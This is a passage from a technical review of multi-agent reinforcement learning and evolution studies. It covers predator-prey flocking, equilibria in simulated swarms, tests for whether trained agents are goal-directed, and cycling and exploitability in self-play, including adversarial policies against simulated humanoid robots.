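Hahn and colleagues state that they built the SELFish model to facilitate flocking, and its predator makes it safer for prey to stay together. If five prey are within range when the predator picks a target, each has a one-in-five chance of being chosen, whereas a lone animal is certain to be chosen. The reward has no term for this advantage, so the agents had to discover how to use it. Measuring how much flocking depends on it would require training prey against a predator that can't be distracted.

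Olson and colleagues had already run that comparison using evolution instead of reinforcement learning. Each game lasted 2,000 steps and put 50 prey with identical genomes against a predator that moved three times as fast. The longer the prey survived, the more copies their genome left. The predators evolved too.

| After 1,200 generations | With confusion | Without confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of prey within 30 units | 12.48 | 0.69 |
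| Runs with a cohesive swarm | 70% | none |
| Survivors out of 50 | 34.7 | 25.5 |

When the predator could not be confused, the prey spread out as much as they could. Swarming also disappeared when the predator could be confused but had only a 60-degree field of view ahead, because few prey were then in view during an attack. Changing a single assumption about the predator was therefore enough to eliminate swarming. These results don't test the selfish herd hypothesis, because prey with identical genomes gain no evolutionary advantage by putting each other in danger. The evolved prey ignored the predator and responded only to other prey.

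In *Evolution of swarming behavior is shaped by how predators attack*, Olson, Knoester and Adami (2018) gave each prey its own genome so that individuals competed. They first used simple simulated attacks instead of a moving predator. When each attack struck the prey nearest to a random location, much as Hamilton imagined, cohesive swarms took more than 5,000 generations to evolve. When attacks always came from outside the group, swarms evolved in fewer than 1,000 generations. Frequent attacks on the densest part of the group prevented swarms from evolving.

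The researchers then let predators evolve alongside the prey. Swarms formed only if attacks became less likely to succeed as the number of prey near the target rose. With this rule, there were on average 26.2 prey within 30 units, compared with 3.9 without it. The researchers present the result as support for the selfish herd. But the rule is almost the same as the confusion formula, except that it counts neighbours whether or not the predator can see them, so the designers had again assumed that crowds are safer. *Boids of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) returns to attack strategies by evolving the local rules that prey use to escape.

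### When both sides learn

*Predator-prey survival pressure is sufficient to evolve swarming behaviors* (Li, Li and Zhao, 2023) criticises earlier experiments, including those using the confusion formula and the similar mechanism in SELFish, for building in a reason to group. It also notes that *Dynamics and risk sharing in groups of selfish individuals* rewards prey for reducing their domains of danger, which encourages them to move closer together.

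In their own experiment, three predators and ten prey learned at the same time, and each side shared one policy. A predator earned +1 for touching a prey, and the prey lost 1. Caught prey stayed in the game. The arena was 2 metres wide and wrapped around at the edges, and both sides had the same top speed. The rules did not make grouped prey harder to catch.

Li and colleagues measured spacing as the average distance from each prey to its nearest neighbour, as a percentage of the greatest possible distance in the arena. Spacing fell from 22% to about 19% over 2,000 training episodes. They measured alignment by comparing each prey's heading with its nearest neighbour's, on a scale from 0 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Alignment rose from 0.65 to about 0.82.

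The change in spacing is small, equivalent to moving from about 31 centimetres apart to 27. Ten prey scattered at random would average about 32. The change in alignment is clearer, since random headings would give 0.64. Both figures are averages over whole episodes, including the time before flocks form. Within an episode, trained prey reached a spacing of about 15% and an alignment of about 0.96.

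Li and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, they trained prey without predators, and neither spacing nor alignment changed, so something about the predators was necessary. In the second, they removed the predators after training, and the prey still aligned with each other. They took this as evidence that the prey were flocking and not merely fleeing in the same direction.

The second control is less convincing than it looks because of how absent predators are encoded. Each prey's observation has six places for predators' relative positions and headings. Empty places are filled with zeros, which also represent a predator at exactly the prey's own position. During the main training runs, the first three places always held real predators, so removing the predators gave the network an input it had probably never received. Because the prey shared a policy and observed their own compass headings,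 they could all have responded to this unfamiliar input by turning towards the same compass direction, without following their neighbours.

A follow-up from the same laboratory, *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (Mi, Li and colleagues, 2026), adds to this doubt. It reports that prey without predators stay aligned but don't move closer together. Prey retrained without being able to observe their neighbours' headings also aligned, whereas Boids-style alignment requires that information.

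### The cost of turning and the shape of the arena

Li and colleagues' reward penalizes movement, although they describe it as based solely on survival. At each step, an agent loses 0.01 times its acceleration and 0.1 times its turning rate. If these terms use the units in the paper's list of settings, the maximum penalties per step are 0.01 for accelerating and 0.05 for turning. Twenty steps of turning as hard as possible would then reduce an agent's reward as much as one step in contact with a predator.

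Agents also turn slowly, by less than 3 degrees per step, so they can't complete a full circle in a 100-step episode. The easiest way to flee is to turn away once and then run straight. Two prey with the same predator behind them would therefore settle on similar headings and score highly for alignment, even if neither could see the other.

The penalty for turning can't produce alignment alone, since prey trained without predators faced it too and didn't align. But the title of Li and colleagues' paper is a little too strong. They showed that predators were enough to produce flocking when turning was slow and penalized, but they report no run with predators and no turning penalty.

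In an arena with walls instead of wrapping edges, the prey flocked in much the same way but also gathered along the walls. When touching a wall carried a penalty of 0.1, they swirled around the arena. The extra penalty slowed learning, so the predators in these walled runs were scripted to head straight for the nearest prey. The swirling therefore didn't come from predators and prey learning together. Mi and colleagues later changed what prey in a walled arena observed, so that the nearest predator always appeared to be at the prey's own position. This removed any information about the predator's direction. The prey still swirled, so the motion seems to be mainly a way to avoid walls.

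In the wrap-around arena, Mi and colleagues found that prey steer towards the line where the two nearest predators are equally far away. When a prey crosses this line, a different predator becomes the nearest, so it turns back towards the line. When the predators stood still, the prey settled close to the line, and when the predators moved, the prey followed it. The nearest predator's position had more influence on turning than anything else the prey observed.

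This suggests that the flock may be a by-product of escape. Prey fleeing the same predators end up along the same line. Li and colleagues had already proposed a similar explanation, in which predators squeeze prey together and line them up.

The effect of speed also fits this explanation. In the 2018 experiments by Olson and colleagues, swarms evolved only when predators were faster, because prey could otherwise outrun them. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, prey with a higher top speed than the predators packed more closely, with a spacing of around 17%. Faster prey should have needed the flock less if it existed mainly for protection, but if it forms where prey flee to, they should get there sooner. One way to test this would be to put a single trained prey among the predators and see whether it goes to the same line alone.

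### A flock that no one gains by leaving

The prey in SELFish flocked even though they survived longer by running straight away from the predator. In 2019, Hahn and colleagues suggested that the flock was an equilibrium, meaning that no animal could do better by being the only one to leave. They tested the idea the following year in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Swarms*.

They put ten prey in the original arena and varied how many used the trained flocking policy and how many used TurnAway. The table rearranges their results to show the choice facing one animal, given what the other nine do. The figures are average survival times in steps.

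| How many of the other nine use TurnAway | The tenth flocks | The tenth uses TurnAway |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 517 | 415 |
| 1 | 561 | 476 |
| 2 | 590 | 530 |
| 3 | 611 | 576 |
| 4 | 612 | 620 |
| 5 | 619 | 642 |
| 6 | 614 | 619 |
| 7 | 610 | 575 |
| 8 | 598 | 412 |
| 9 | 582 | 183 |

If everyone flocks, each animal survives for 517 steps on average, while a lone deserter survives for only 415. The deserter dies sooner because the predator can easily catch an animal alone in open space. Hahn and colleagues call this disadvantage social pressure and conclude that a flock can hold together even when it isn't the best arrangement for its members.

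In a second equilibrium, seven prey use TurnAway and three flock. Those using TurnAway survive for 619 steps, and each would survive for 614 if it switched to flocking. Those that flock survive for 610 steps, and each would survive for 575 if it switched to TurnAway. All ten live longer than they would if they all flocked, but no single prey can move the group from full flocking to this equilibrium. Three would have to leave the flock at the same time to survive longer than they had in it (530 steps against 517), and even then each of the three could do better still by going back.

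In 2019, Hahn and colleagues compared the flock to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two suspects does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. The comparison doesn't quite fit, because the better choice in the table depends on what the other prey do, and TurnAway is the better choice only when four to six of them use it.

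The training method also favours flocking. Every prey gets a copy of the same network, so they must all flock or all use TurnAway, and the population can't reach the better mixture. If all ten used TurnAway, one learner that switched to flocking would live for 582 steps instead of 183. The researchers would then copy its policy to the rest, and once everyone flocked, no single learner would gain by switching back.

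These numbers depend heavily on the conditions. In this experiment, caught prey reappeared in the densest part of the flock, which Hahn and colleagues chose so that returning prey wouldn't disturb it. This may have favored prey that flock, because they restarted already surrounded by others, whereas TurnAway prey ignore their neighbors. In the 2019 experiment, caught prey reappeared at random places, and TurnAway did better than flocking. Some of those tests also used a different number of prey, so the change in where prey reappeared may not explain the whole reversal.

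The size of the arena mattered too. When it was twice as wide, a population of TurnAway prey outlived a population that flocked. When it was half as wide, one equilibrium had four prey using TurnAway and six flocking. Both tests reused the flocking policy trained in the original arena, without further training. The prey could also choose between only two policies, so a third might do better than either and break up the flock.

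Ivanov and Palamas (2022), in *Collective Adaptation in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a similar difference between individual and group benefit. Their prey learned to find food and avoid a predator that switched to whichever prey had most recently come into view. Grouping seemed to prolong individual lives without reducing the predator's total catch, as in Hamilton's pond. They also compared prey that always knew where the predator was with prey that saw only their surroundings. However, the paper contradicts itself about which kind of prey formed groups, so it doesn't show whether always knowing the predator's position affects grouping.

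### Flocks without predators

Agents can also learn to group when nothing is hunting them. In *Learning to flock in open space by avoiding collisions and staying together* (2025), agents that learned to avoid both crowding and separation formed a well-aligned flock. The goal already required them to stay together, so the alignment was the only part they discovered themselves. The best policy was to match neighbours' headings and, at longer distances, to move closer as well.

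*Emergent aggregation from collective foraging* (2026) goes further by leaving other agents out of the reward. Its agents learn to search for targets they can't see, and form groups because grouping helps them forage. Trained prey that have to eat as well as escape might therefore flock for food, for safety or for both. One could tell these motives apart by varying the amount of food and the danger from predators, and measuring how each affects the spacing between prey.

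## Two readings: pursuit of a goal or learned response

When the prey in Mi and colleagues' study head for the line between two predators, they could be looking for the safest place, or they could simply be turning away from whichever predator is nearest. Both descriptions fit the recorded paths. Explanations based on competition, game theory or ecology don't show which is right, because they address why a behaviour benefits the agent and not how the agent produces it.

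Goal-directed behaviour depends on an action's expected outcome and the value of that outcome, so it changes when either changes. A learned response is triggered by a cue because responding to that cue was rewarded in the past, and it persists even after the outcome or its value has changed.

### The case for goals

The best evidence for the goal reading comes from hide-and-seek. Hiders build forts during the preparation phase, before any reward is available, and seekers combine a locked ramp with a box to get over a wall. Each side also counters the other's methods. The walls and objects are in different places each episode, so a memorised sequence of movements wouldn't work. The short description "stay out of the seekers' sight" covers both pushing a box in one room and dragging a ramp in another, whereas a list of rules might need an entry for each arrangement.

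But the foresight may lie in the training process. During training, the critic's forecasts reinforced pushing a box into a doorway. The trained agent plays without the critic, so its policy can push the box without forecasting anything. Hiders that couldn't lock a ramp pulled it indoors instead, but they had trained in that version of the game. Training found the alternative, which is different from a single hider changing its plan when the usual one fails.

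### The case for learned responses

Suppose an evader in an open arena observes only the direction of its pursuer. At first it moves at random. When the pursuer is to the north, it tends to survive longer if it moves south than if it moves north, so training makes "south" more likely for that observation. After enough games, the policy amounts to four rules, such as "if the pursuer is to the north, go south." None of these rules represents capture, so the agent would keep running even if the pursuer became harmless.

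Simple rules can work well. Prey that used TurnAway outlived SELFish's trained flocks in the 2019 tests, and Mugan and MacIver's habit-based prey did about as well as planners in open water. In the simplest chase, the optimal strategy is itself a simple rule, which is to run directly away. Much chasing and fleeing could therefore come from simple responses like these.

The learned-response reading can fit any behavior, because a long enough table of responses can reproduce any policy. It is therefore informative only when the proposed cues are few and simple enough to predict what the agent will do in a new setting. Nobody has written down a short list of cues that would lead an agent to build a fort.

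### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He argues that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps them predict what it will do.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. They moved a triangle around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons, and compared two kinds of explanation for its path. "Device" explanations choose each move from the last move and the type of cell in front. "Agent" explanations assume that the triangle is heading for one of the balloons, with some rate of error. Starting from even odds,

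P(agent | path) = G / (G + R),

where G is the probability of the observed moves averaged over the goals, and R is the probability averaged over the rules. Their figures give these odds:

| Path | Better explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps in circles | rule | more than 250 million to 1 |
| Straight to a balloon | goal | about 940 to 1 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | goal | about 98,000 to 1 |
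| 100 random moves | rule | about 12 to 1 |

The roundabout path is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one, because the balloon was hard to reach and simple rules don't explain the long route well.

The answer depends on which explanations the researcher includes. A path that followed the walls also looked rule-based, but "avoid walls" was not one of the four goals. For a fleeing agent, the goal "stay far from the pursuer" and the rule "turn away from the pursuer" are about equally short. Orseau and colleagues describe the thermostat as a similar borderline case. At the other extreme, their example is the policy network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program. The network only reacts to the board, but "it wants to win" is a far simpler description than a list of its weights. On Dennett's view, then, a policy can consist entirely of responses and still have a goal.

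MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, developed the same idea into a score called maximum-entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better an observer can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function, U, than by guessing at random:

MEG = max over β of the average of Σ [ ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/n) ].

The average is over games the agent plays, and the sum is over its decisions in each game. In situation s, the agent takes action a out of n available actions. π_β is the most random policy that achieves a given average utility. For a single decision, it chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), so it chooses at random when β = 0 and nearly always chooses the best action when β is large. Because the measure takes the maximum over β, an agent that often chooses badly can still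 count as pursuing a goal.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse sees whether cheese is on its left or its right. U is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. If the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting β is ln 2, because this makes the predicted probability of moving towards the cheese 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln ½ = −0.69 for random guessing. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and so does a mouse that always avoids it, because β can be negative.

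A high score for survival would show that an evader moves as expected of an agent trying to survive. It would not rule out that the evader follows a simple rule, since TurnAway could also score well. A low score is hard to interpret too. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid world, even optimal agents scored lower for reaching it, because more policies could succeed. By the same logic, an evader much faster than its pursuer would score low for survival even if it played perfectly.

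They also proved that if an agent's decisions affect a later outcome only through an intermediate one, its score for the intermediate outcome is at least as high as its score for the later one, provided that the measure considers every possible utility function over each outcome. If prey can avoid capture only by staying unseen, they will therefore appear at least as directed towards hiding as towards survival, so a high score for hiding doesn't show that they ultimately pursue hiding.

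### The devaluation test

Psychologists who study animals use a stricter criterion. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* defines goal-directed action as combining knowledge of an action's consequences with the value of the outcome. Experimenters can change either one and see whether the action changes.

*Investigating habits* describes an early experiment by Adams that lowered the value of a food reward. Animals learned to press a lever for food. The experimenter then paired the food with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, and returned the animals to the lever. The lever delivered no food during this test, so the animals couldn't learn from eating it that pressing was no longer worthwhile. Animals with moderate training nevertheless pressed less, which suggests that their pressing depended on expecting the food and on how much they now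 wanted it. After extended training, animals may keep pressing even when the food has lost its value, which psychologists call a habit.

*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes another procedure, contingency degradation, in which the experimenter delivers food whether or not the animal presses the lever, and pressing declines. In hide-and-seek, an experimenter could reproduce devaluation by making hiding lose points, and contingency degradation by making standing behind a wall no better for staying hidden than standing in the open.

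Devaluation is harder to carry out on a trained agent than on a rat, because a standard policy network never receives the reward as an input. If researchers reverse the hiding reward in the game's code without training the hider further, it will act as before. If they do train it further, it will eventually stop hiding, whether it was pursuing a goal or had only learned responses. To tell the two apart, researchers have to inform the agent of the new value without letting it practise hiding.

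With agents that plan using a learned model, such as TDMPC-2, researchers might be able to change the reward the model predicts for being hidden and then watch the agent's first move. In people, Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, linked model-based learning to sensitivity to devaluation.

Failing the test isn't conclusive either. In earlier experiments, people ate one of two foods until they were full, and many then kept pressing the key that earned it. Some researchers concluded that these people had formed habits after a single day's training. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that they still wanted the food, perhaps to eat later. The team repeated the experiment with money, and devalued one of the two rewards by making it signal a loss. Most of the 107 students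 analysed adjusted their behaviour, and three days of training produced no more habit-like responding than one. Those who didn't adjust were more likely to have misunderstood the change. A hider that keeps hiding after devaluation may likewise have had no way to detect the change.

### What would the agent do in a different world?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and block the water is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. The paper's example of an agent is a mouse in the middle of three icy squares. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the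 probability of cheese on the right falls to 0.1, going right gets it with probability only 0.3, and a mouse that knows this should go left.

The definition depends on whether the change comes before or after the agent settles on its policy. The agent can take a "pre-policy" intervention into account, but a "post-policy" intervention happens without its knowledge. Most trained policies would change only with retraining. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that the training process is an agent but that the policy it produces generally is not.

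The learned-response reading fits much of the evidence from hide-and-seek. Hiders learned to counter ramps over millions of episodes, which shows that training produced the adaptation. It is less certain that the trained policy does not also adapt, because the hiders' network has memory. It could adapt within an episode if it detected that a fort no longer kept seekers out, and only an experiment can show whether it does.

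### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Even if an agent is pursuing a goal, its behaviour may not reveal which one. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), and identified their large number as a key difficulty. In the trivial case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out.

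The ambiguity remains after such silly cases are excluded. Take a chase that ends only when the evader is caught, at step T. One designer gives the evader −1 for capture, and another gives it +1 for each step before capture. With discount factor γ, the returns are

A = −γᵀ and B = 1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹ = (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) = (1 + A)/(1 − γ).

Any increase in A raises B by a fixed multiple of that increase, so the two rewards rank every possible policy in the same order. With γ = 0.9 and capture at step 10, A is about −0.35 and B about 6.5. An observer who watched every game could never tell whether the agent was avoiding A's penalty or collecting B's points for staying alive. MEG can't distinguish them either, because its value stays the same when a utility function is rescaled or shifted.

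This ambiguity is harmless because the two rewards lead to the same behaviour. Ambiguity matters more when rewards lead to the same behaviour in training but not elsewhere. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that, for agents whose objective also favours random actions, behaviour under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments can identify the reward. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that experiments can identify a goal in principle, but only under strong assumptions. The agent must see everything relevant, act optimally and generalise perfectly to new environments, and the experimenter must be free to design those environments. Hide-and-seek agents violate at least the first assumption, because the game depends on their not seeing everything.

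Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. One of their reasons is that goals can be described at different levels of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese or just relief from hunger, and each of these possibilities can be divided further. Another reason is that when two mice choose at the same time, each one's best move depends on the other's, which quickly makes the calculation intractable.

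The second objection applies to evaders that learn alongside pursuers, but researchers can avoid it by freezing the pursuer, which makes it part of the environment. The granularity problem is harder to avoid, but a researcher rarely needs to identify one goal among all possible goals. It may be enough to separate two or three that predict different moves. The measures' designers also claim less than the criticism implies. Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective, and MacDermott and colleagues say that MEG measures the evidence a chosen set of variables provides.

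### Hiding without a reward for escape

The simulated prey that lures a predator around an obstacle to reach food also shows how easily an observer can name the wrong goal. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, call the two animals a "mouse" and a "cat". An observer would naturally say that the mouse wants to eat and to avoid being eaten. Its objective mentions neither. It maximises

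H₀ + γH₁ + γ²H₂ + …,

where Hₜ is the entropy of its choice of action at step t, a measure of how varied its moves are. Choosing equally among nine moves gives an entropy of ln 9, or about 2.2. A dead mouse has only one option, to stay where it is, so its entropy is zero forever.

A mouse that dies therefore loses up to 2.2 per step. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge that their objective implicitly includes a survival instinct. So the study shows that the goal an observer would name needn't appear explicitly in the objective, but it doesn't show that hiding can arise without any pressure to survive.

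They also tested a mouse that earned a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive. It used the same trick, but 90% of its circuits were clockwise, whereas the variety-seeking mouse went each way about equally often. Counting the directions of many circuits would therefore distinguish the two objectives, though a recording of one circuit wouldn't be enough. This works only because the researchers knew which objectives to compare. Another objective that rewarded survival and a little variety might produce the same mixture.

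The variety-seeking mouse runs from the cat when its energy is high and risks capture to reach food when its energy is low. An algorithm that compared consequences calculated the best policy in advance for every combination of energy level and positions. The mouse could therefore look up each action in a table, even though its actions seem to change with the value of their outcomes. Adams's animals differed from the mouse because they had never pressed the lever for food that made them ill.

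The cat is more likely to move towards the mouse than away from it, and it doesn't learn or plan. Someone watching the chase could still easily credit both animals with strategies.

### A wall that becomes transparent

A hider stands behind a wall with a seeker on the other side. It may have learned to stay out of the seeker's sight, or to keep a wall between itself and the seeker. Walls blocked both sight and movement in every training game, so both rules led to the same position, and no number of training games could show which one the hider had learned.

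Suppose the wall becomes transparent but still blocks movement, and another wall nearby is opaque. If the hider is trying to stay out of sight, it should move to the opaque wall. If it has learned to stop whenever a wall separates it from the seeker, it should stay where it is.

But this test doesn't fully separate the two readings, because the hider can now see the seeker through the glass. A hider that had learned the response "when a seeker comes into view, move until it disappears" would also leave. One-way glass, which only the seeker can see through, would remove this cue. The hider would then need to have learned beforehand that such glass doesn't conceal it, because even a perfect planner can't respond to a change it can't know about.

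A hider might also be trying to stay out of reach rather than out of sight. If so, it has no reason to move from behind a solid glass wall. An opaque curtain that the hider has learned seekers can walk through would test this. The table gives the predicted moves, assuming a safer place is available and the hider's sensors register both glass and curtains as walls.

| What controls the hider | Clear glass | One-way glass | Curtain |
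|---|---|---|---|
| Goal of staying out of sight | moves | moves | stays |
| Goal of staying out of reach | stays | stays | moves |
| Response to a wall between it and the seeker | stays | stays | stays |
| Response to a seeker in view | moves | stays | stays |

The three columns together separate all four possibilities, though no single column does. More complicated goals and cues could still produce the same pattern, so a researcher would have to state the candidates before running the test.

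The hardest part is teaching the hider about the glass without teaching it how to respond. If it played ordinary games with one-way glass, it would lose points whenever it stood behind the glass and would eventually learn to avoid it by trial and error. Baker and colleagues' set-up may offer a way round this, because the same network controls both hiders and seekers. Researchers could let the network encounter one-way glass only as a seeker, from the side it can see through, and then place it behind the glass as a hider. If it moved away at once, that would be good evidence that it had used what it knew about sight to choose a hiding place, since no earlier reward could have taught it to avoid the glass while hiding. Staying put would be harder to interpret, because what the network learned by looking through the glass as a seeker might not carry over to its play as a hider.

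## Does training reach an equilibrium, keep progressing or cycle?

If competition drives learning, two agents that keep adapting to each other should keep improving. According to game theory, improvement should stop once they reach an equilibrium. The agents may also cycle instead, with each side returning to strategies it had abandoned.

### Two hedges

Suppose a hider can use the left or right hedge, and a seeker checks one. The two take turns training, and each trains until it has a best response to the other's current behavior.

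The hider starts behind the left hedge, so the seeker learns to check there. The hider then learns to use the right hedge, and the seeker learns to check that one. Now the hider's best response is the left hedge again, and after one more change by the seeker both are back where they started. Neither side gets better at the game, even though the learner's win rate rises from 0 to 100% in every round of training. At equilibrium each would choose between the hedges at random with equal probability, but the best response to a predictable opponent is to always pick the same hedge, which makes the learner predictable too.

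In 1951, George Brown proposed a method now called fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past choices. In this example, both players start on the left, and a player with two equally good options repeats its last choice. The table shows the hider's average at the furthest point of each swing.

| Rounds played | Share of rounds in the left hedge |
|---|---|
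| 1 | 100% |
| 7 | 14% |
| 21 | 71% |
| 43 | 35% |
| 73 | 62% |

The average approaches 50%, but the hider keeps switching, staying in one hedge for 6 rounds, then in the other for 14, then 22, then 30. If a researcher saved only the latest hider, a seeker that knew its choice would find it every time.

Training against past copies borrows this idea, since a learner that meets many old opponents can't specialise in beating the newest one. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) notes that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium. Real systems fall short of this ideal because their networks only approximate best responses and researchers usually keep the latest policy rather than the average.

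Some games, such as the open chase, have no loop like this. Fleeing and pursuing in a straight line are best replies to each other, so agents that took turns adapting would settle on those strategies.

### What a rising score means

An evader's score can rise because it has improved or because its pursuers have got worse. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (Simione and Nolfi, 2019) therefore distinguishes progress against current opponents (local), earlier opponents (historical) and all possible opponents (global). The hider with two hedges makes local progress every time it trains but no historical progress, because it always loses to half of the seekers it has already met.

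Measuring exploitability avoids this problem. Researchers freeze the policy they want to test and train a new opponent against it. Then

exploitability ≥ the new opponent's average score − the value of the game.

With two hedges, an equilibrium hider gets caught half the time. If a frozen hider uses the left hedge in 62% of games, a new seeker will learn to always check the left and will catch it 62% of the time. The hider's exploitability is the difference between those rates, 12 percentage points. A hider that always goes left has an exploitability of 50 points.

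The formula gives only a lower bound because the new opponent may miss a weakness. It also requires the value of the game, which nobody knows for most simulated games. In those games, researchers can still report how much worse a policy does against the new opponent than against its training partners.

### Evolving players of tag

Researchers ran into these problems in the 1990s, when they studied pursuit with artificial evolution, which copies and varies the better-scoring members of a population. In *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag* (1994), Reynolds evolved short programs that played tag in pairs. Each program took as input its opponent's position and whether it was currently "it", and returned a steering angle. Its score was the fraction of each 25-step game in which it was not "it", averaged over 24 games against six random members of the population.

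Players in Reynolds's game of tag could turn instantly, so the best strategy was again to chase or flee in a straight line. Reynolds measured progress by testing programs against an optimal player, which the population never faced in training. In a run where "it" moved 25% faster, the optimal player avoided being "it" 93% of the time against the first, random programs. After evolution had produced 22,000 more programs, that figure was about 60%, and it later drifted to between 55 and 60%. One of the best final programs scored 49.3% over 100 games against the optimal player, where an equally good player would average 50%.

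Competition alone can therefore bring players close to a known optimum. But this game favours steady progress, because each role has one best strategy that doesn't depend on guessing what the opponent will do.

Weak opponents could still limit learning. In another run, a pursuer survived by catching incompetent evaders, although it could never have caught a good one. When both players had the same speed, evaders turned about aimlessly until the pursuer came close, and only then ran. Movement carried no penalty, so this was not a way to save energy, although it looked like one. A distant pursuer posed no threat at equal speed, so there was little selection pressure to improve how evaders behaved at long range.

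### Robots that lost a skill

*Co-Evolution and Ontogenetic Change in Competing Robots*, by Floreano, Nolfi and Mondada, describes a game that was harder to master. Two small wheeled robots, a predator and its prey, competed in a walled arena 47 centimetres square. The predator could see the prey at a distance. The prey had only short-range sensors but could move twice as fast. Both scores depended only on how long the prey went untouched, up to about 35 seconds. *God Save the Red Queen! Competition in Co-Evolutionary Robotics* lists obstacle avoidance, straight navigation and visual tracking among the behaviours that emerged in an experiment with the same kind of robots.

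Evolving 20 predators and 20 prey for 25 generations on the real robots took about 40 hours. At generation 13, the prey raced around the arena, and the predator attacked only within a certain range. By generation 20, the prey spun on the spot and dodged when the predator got near. Staying in place worked better than racing because fast-moving prey often noticed the predator too late. When the predator missed, it made a small circle and attacked again.

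Predators that found their prey so quickly had little need to avoid walls, and within a few generations they lost the ability. The prey went back to racing along the walls, which worked again because predators that missed them crashed.

Floreano and colleagues tested for lasting progress with a "Master Tournament", in which the best individual of each generation played the best opponents from every generation. If a population keeps improving, its later members should score higher. In simulated runs of 100 generations, they didn't reliably do so, and some early individuals could defeat later ones. The researchers describe a limit cycle, in which both sides keep rediscovering the same kinds of strategy.

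Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller had already proposed testing individuals against their opponents' ancestors. They worked with simulated pursuers and evaders whose eyes evolved along with their behaviour. According to Floreano and colleagues, some of these agents could beat opponents from many generations earlier, though other runs produced no successful pursuers and evaders. Cycling was common in these experiments, but some runs made historical progress.

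In the robot work, predators that evolved against a single, fixed prey from an earlier contest did worse than predators that evolved alongside changing prey. This bears directly on the autocurriculum view because it suggests that agents can learn more from a sequence of opponents than from one expert, even if the sequence eventually repeats. Floreano and colleagues claim this only for certain circumstances, and the result came from a different environment than Baker and colleagues' hide-and-seek experiment, which lacked this comparison.

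The obvious remedy for forgetting is to keep a "hall of fame" of past champions and make every new robot compete against all of them. Floreano and colleagues report that this produced steady progress. However, Nolfi and Simione later found that robots that evolved against the full archive got better at beating it but were less effective overall than robots that evolved without one, possibly because they had specialised in the archived opponents.

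Simione and Nolfi proposed a different filter, which discards robots that have only learned to beat particular opponents. Ten robots from a population of 80 evolve against ten selected opponents for 100 generations. The algorithm then tests them against all 80 opponents and keeps only those that rank well overall. Machine-learning researchers use held-out data in the same way to detect overfitting. Simione and Nolfi report that this method produced long-term global progress in a predator-prey game, which they say earlier experiments had not shown. Behaviour also became more complex over the generations, although performance sometimes improved without added complexity.

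### Opponents that win by falling over

Modern self-play uses far more training and usually includes past opponents, which might make its policies hard to exploit. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies* (2019), using simulated robots that another team had trained by self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps. They froze each "victim" and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million steps.

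In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The original blocker won 47% of games, while the new one won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and seeing it led the runner to make bad moves. Gleave and colleagues confirmed this by showing the runner a typical starting position for the blocker instead of its real position. The table gives the share of games the blocker won.

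| | Runner sees the blocker | Runner can't see the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Original blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial blocker | 86% | 1% |

These four policies form the same kind of loop as the two hedges. The adversarial blocker beats the sighted runner, the blind runner beats the adversarial blocker, the original blocker beats the blind runner, and the sighted runner narrowly beats the original blocker. If these were the only policies, both sides would have to mix them. The runner would use its sighted policy in about 66% of games, the blocker would use its original policy in about 73%, and the blocker would win about 57% of games.

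Merely unfamiliar opponents did not have this effect on the sighted runner. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games against it. In a penalty shoot-out, however, such opponents won 30 to 50% of games, so the victims there were more vulnerable to unfamiliar behaviour.

Further training against the adversary removed that weakness, but a second adversary exploited another by getting in the runner's way. Gleave and colleagues take this as a sign that repeated rounds of training might protect against a wider range of opponents. Four-legged robots, which have fewer joints to control and observe, were less vulnerable than humanoids.

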